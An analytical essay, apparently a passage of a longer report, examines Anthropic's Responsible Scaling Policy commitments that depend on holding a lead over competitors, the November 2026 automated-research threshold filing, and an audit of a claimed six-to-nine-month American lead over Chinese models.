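The same policy contains the clearest promise any company has made about what it will do with a lead. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current on December 2. An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

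| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
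| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment concerns a forward lag, since it applies when Anthropic reaches the threshold and its rivals are not about to follow. But the policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", so one reader could accept a lead of six months while another requires two years. It also doesn't specify whether a rival's private models count, but they presumably do, because a competitor only has to develop a model, not release it.

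The standard of proof favors going ahead over delaying. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody else is close before it starts a delay, but it can end the delay once it stops believing that its lead is significant. A company worried mainly about losing a race would want this standard, while one worried mainly about moving too fast would keep waiting until there was clear evidence of a rival.

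The commitments also don't cover the case people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead, and its competitors can't all make a strong argument for safety, so neither commitment to delay applies and Anthropic has to rely on its own judgment. Since April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and the training delay Anthropic announced in November shows that it sometimes will.

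Anthropic may then argue that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create, an argument it calls a marginal risk analysis. If it relies partly on this argument when the overall risk is high, it must use its regular risk report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe the benefits of going ahead. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Under the policy, Anthropic will also admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small.

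Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy's text. Those two people therefore seem to decide whether Anthropic has a "significant lead". If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. This is a useful check because executives who decide that the lead has gone need approval from both bodies to cite rivals' behavior as a main reason to continue.

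Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter and simpler. From 2023 until version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic feared that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead.

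OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take other developers into account. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' policies. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind states that its approach reduces risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI uses the idea of marginal risk in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Both passages concern what other developers do, and neither depends on the company being ahead.

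Judging releases by marginal risk indirectly gives a leader more responsibility. The first company to release a model that can break into well-defended networks adds a great deal to the danger, while the fifth adds less because criminals already have four others. A developer that is ahead in a dangerous skill is therefore less able to argue that its release adds little risk than one that is behind. The relevant lead is in that skill, measured against other models that criminals can use.

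Anterola and colleagues also found that the companies define danger differently, which makes it hard to tell which one has crossed a line first. OpenAI's highest level for hacking has no equivalent at the other two companies. Anthropic stopped giving hacking its own threshold in version 3.0. Its commitment on leading would therefore not apply to a lead in hacking alone, even though Mythos Preview became famous for hacking.

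Anterola and colleagues propose a common test for automated AI research: measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a model breaks it. They argue that the test would fit the language of all three companies. It would also make Anthropic's commitment easier to check, because an auditor could apply the same test to Anthropic and its competitors.

### Whether Anthropic's commitment applies now

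Anthropic came close to meeting the first condition in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a November 10 filing in which the company stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on its current models.

A developer can meet the threshold in two ways. It can have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it can see or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with a trend that seems likely to speed up further. Twice the normal rate means two years of normal growth in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

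Whether Anthropic had reached an acceleration factor of two was a close call. In August, the company put the factor below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

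The November determination doesn't clearly trigger the commitment, which applies only if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model. On November 9, the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The filing gives no date for the future models it relies on. METR saw forecasts for such models, but Anthropic had them redacted, along with other information it thought could speed up its competitors.

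The second condition is harder to meet. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and its competitors have the same reason to keep such evidence secret. The public evidence suggests otherwise, since OpenAI's pretraining has sped up sharply and Amodei himself says American developers are rarely far apart.

Even OpenAI's lead of almost a year with GPT-4 would have been hard to prove at the time, because OpenAI would have needed to see what Anthropic and Google were building. A promise that depends on the leader being sure of its lead will rarely take effect, and I don't expect this one to delay any model while the leading companies remain so close and so secretive.

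### Auditing a claim of six to nine months

Chhabra's statement at the Aspen Security Forum is a good claim to test because it is specific and he has inside knowledge. "We actually do have a pretty good handle on the lead," he said, according to Seth, before calling six to nine months "kind of an average if you look at models". Bauschard asks which capabilities a claimed lead covers, how large it is and how long it will last. The model, the rival and the date matter just as much here, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day after Chhabra spoke.

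| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 and American releases, on July 15 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 and American releases, on July 16 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 and the first Anthropic release above its score | 3.3 |
| Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview's first internal use | 4.7 |
| Kimi K3 and American releases, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Wait from July 16 for China's trend to reach Mythos Preview's score | 7.7 |

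(All rows except the fifth use the ECI. The first counts from Gemini 3 Pro and would be shorter if another Chinese model had already passed Kimi K2.6. The third assumes that Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to score above 157.3.)

Chhabra claimed an American lead of six to nine months without specifying a capability. For general capability, that is consistent with the average American lead over China since 2023 and with CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4. For building web pages, the claim was wrong the next day, when Kimi K3 outperformed the American models.

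He also did not say whether he meant a forward or a backward lag. The figure fits the evidence well as a forward lag, since Chinese developers needed nearly eight more months to match Mythos Preview. As a backward lag, it was reasonable on July 15 but too long on July 16, unless one adds about a month because American companies may hold their models longer before release.

The size of a lead also depends on who is being compared. Chhabra was comparing the United States with China, but a listener could easily have taken the figure for Anthropic's own lead. By release dates, Anthropic was only about three months ahead of Moonshot, because OpenAI had been the first American company to pass Kimi K3's level.

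His confidence was harder to justify than the figure. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone means the lag could be from 3.1 to 7.3 months. Anthropic may know more than the public about its own private models, but it has no inside knowledge of OpenAI's or Moonshot's. A more careful claim would have been that American models had led by about seven months on average since 2023, and that the lead at any moment could be several months shorter or longer.

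The claim also supported Anthropic's call for tighter export controls, at a time when Congress was preparing bills to restrict China's access to chips and the equipment for making them. A legislator deciding on those bills needed to know how much the controls would lengthen the lead. Chhabra's only estimate of a possible longer lead concerned distillation, which a developer can do through an ordinary account without importing chips.
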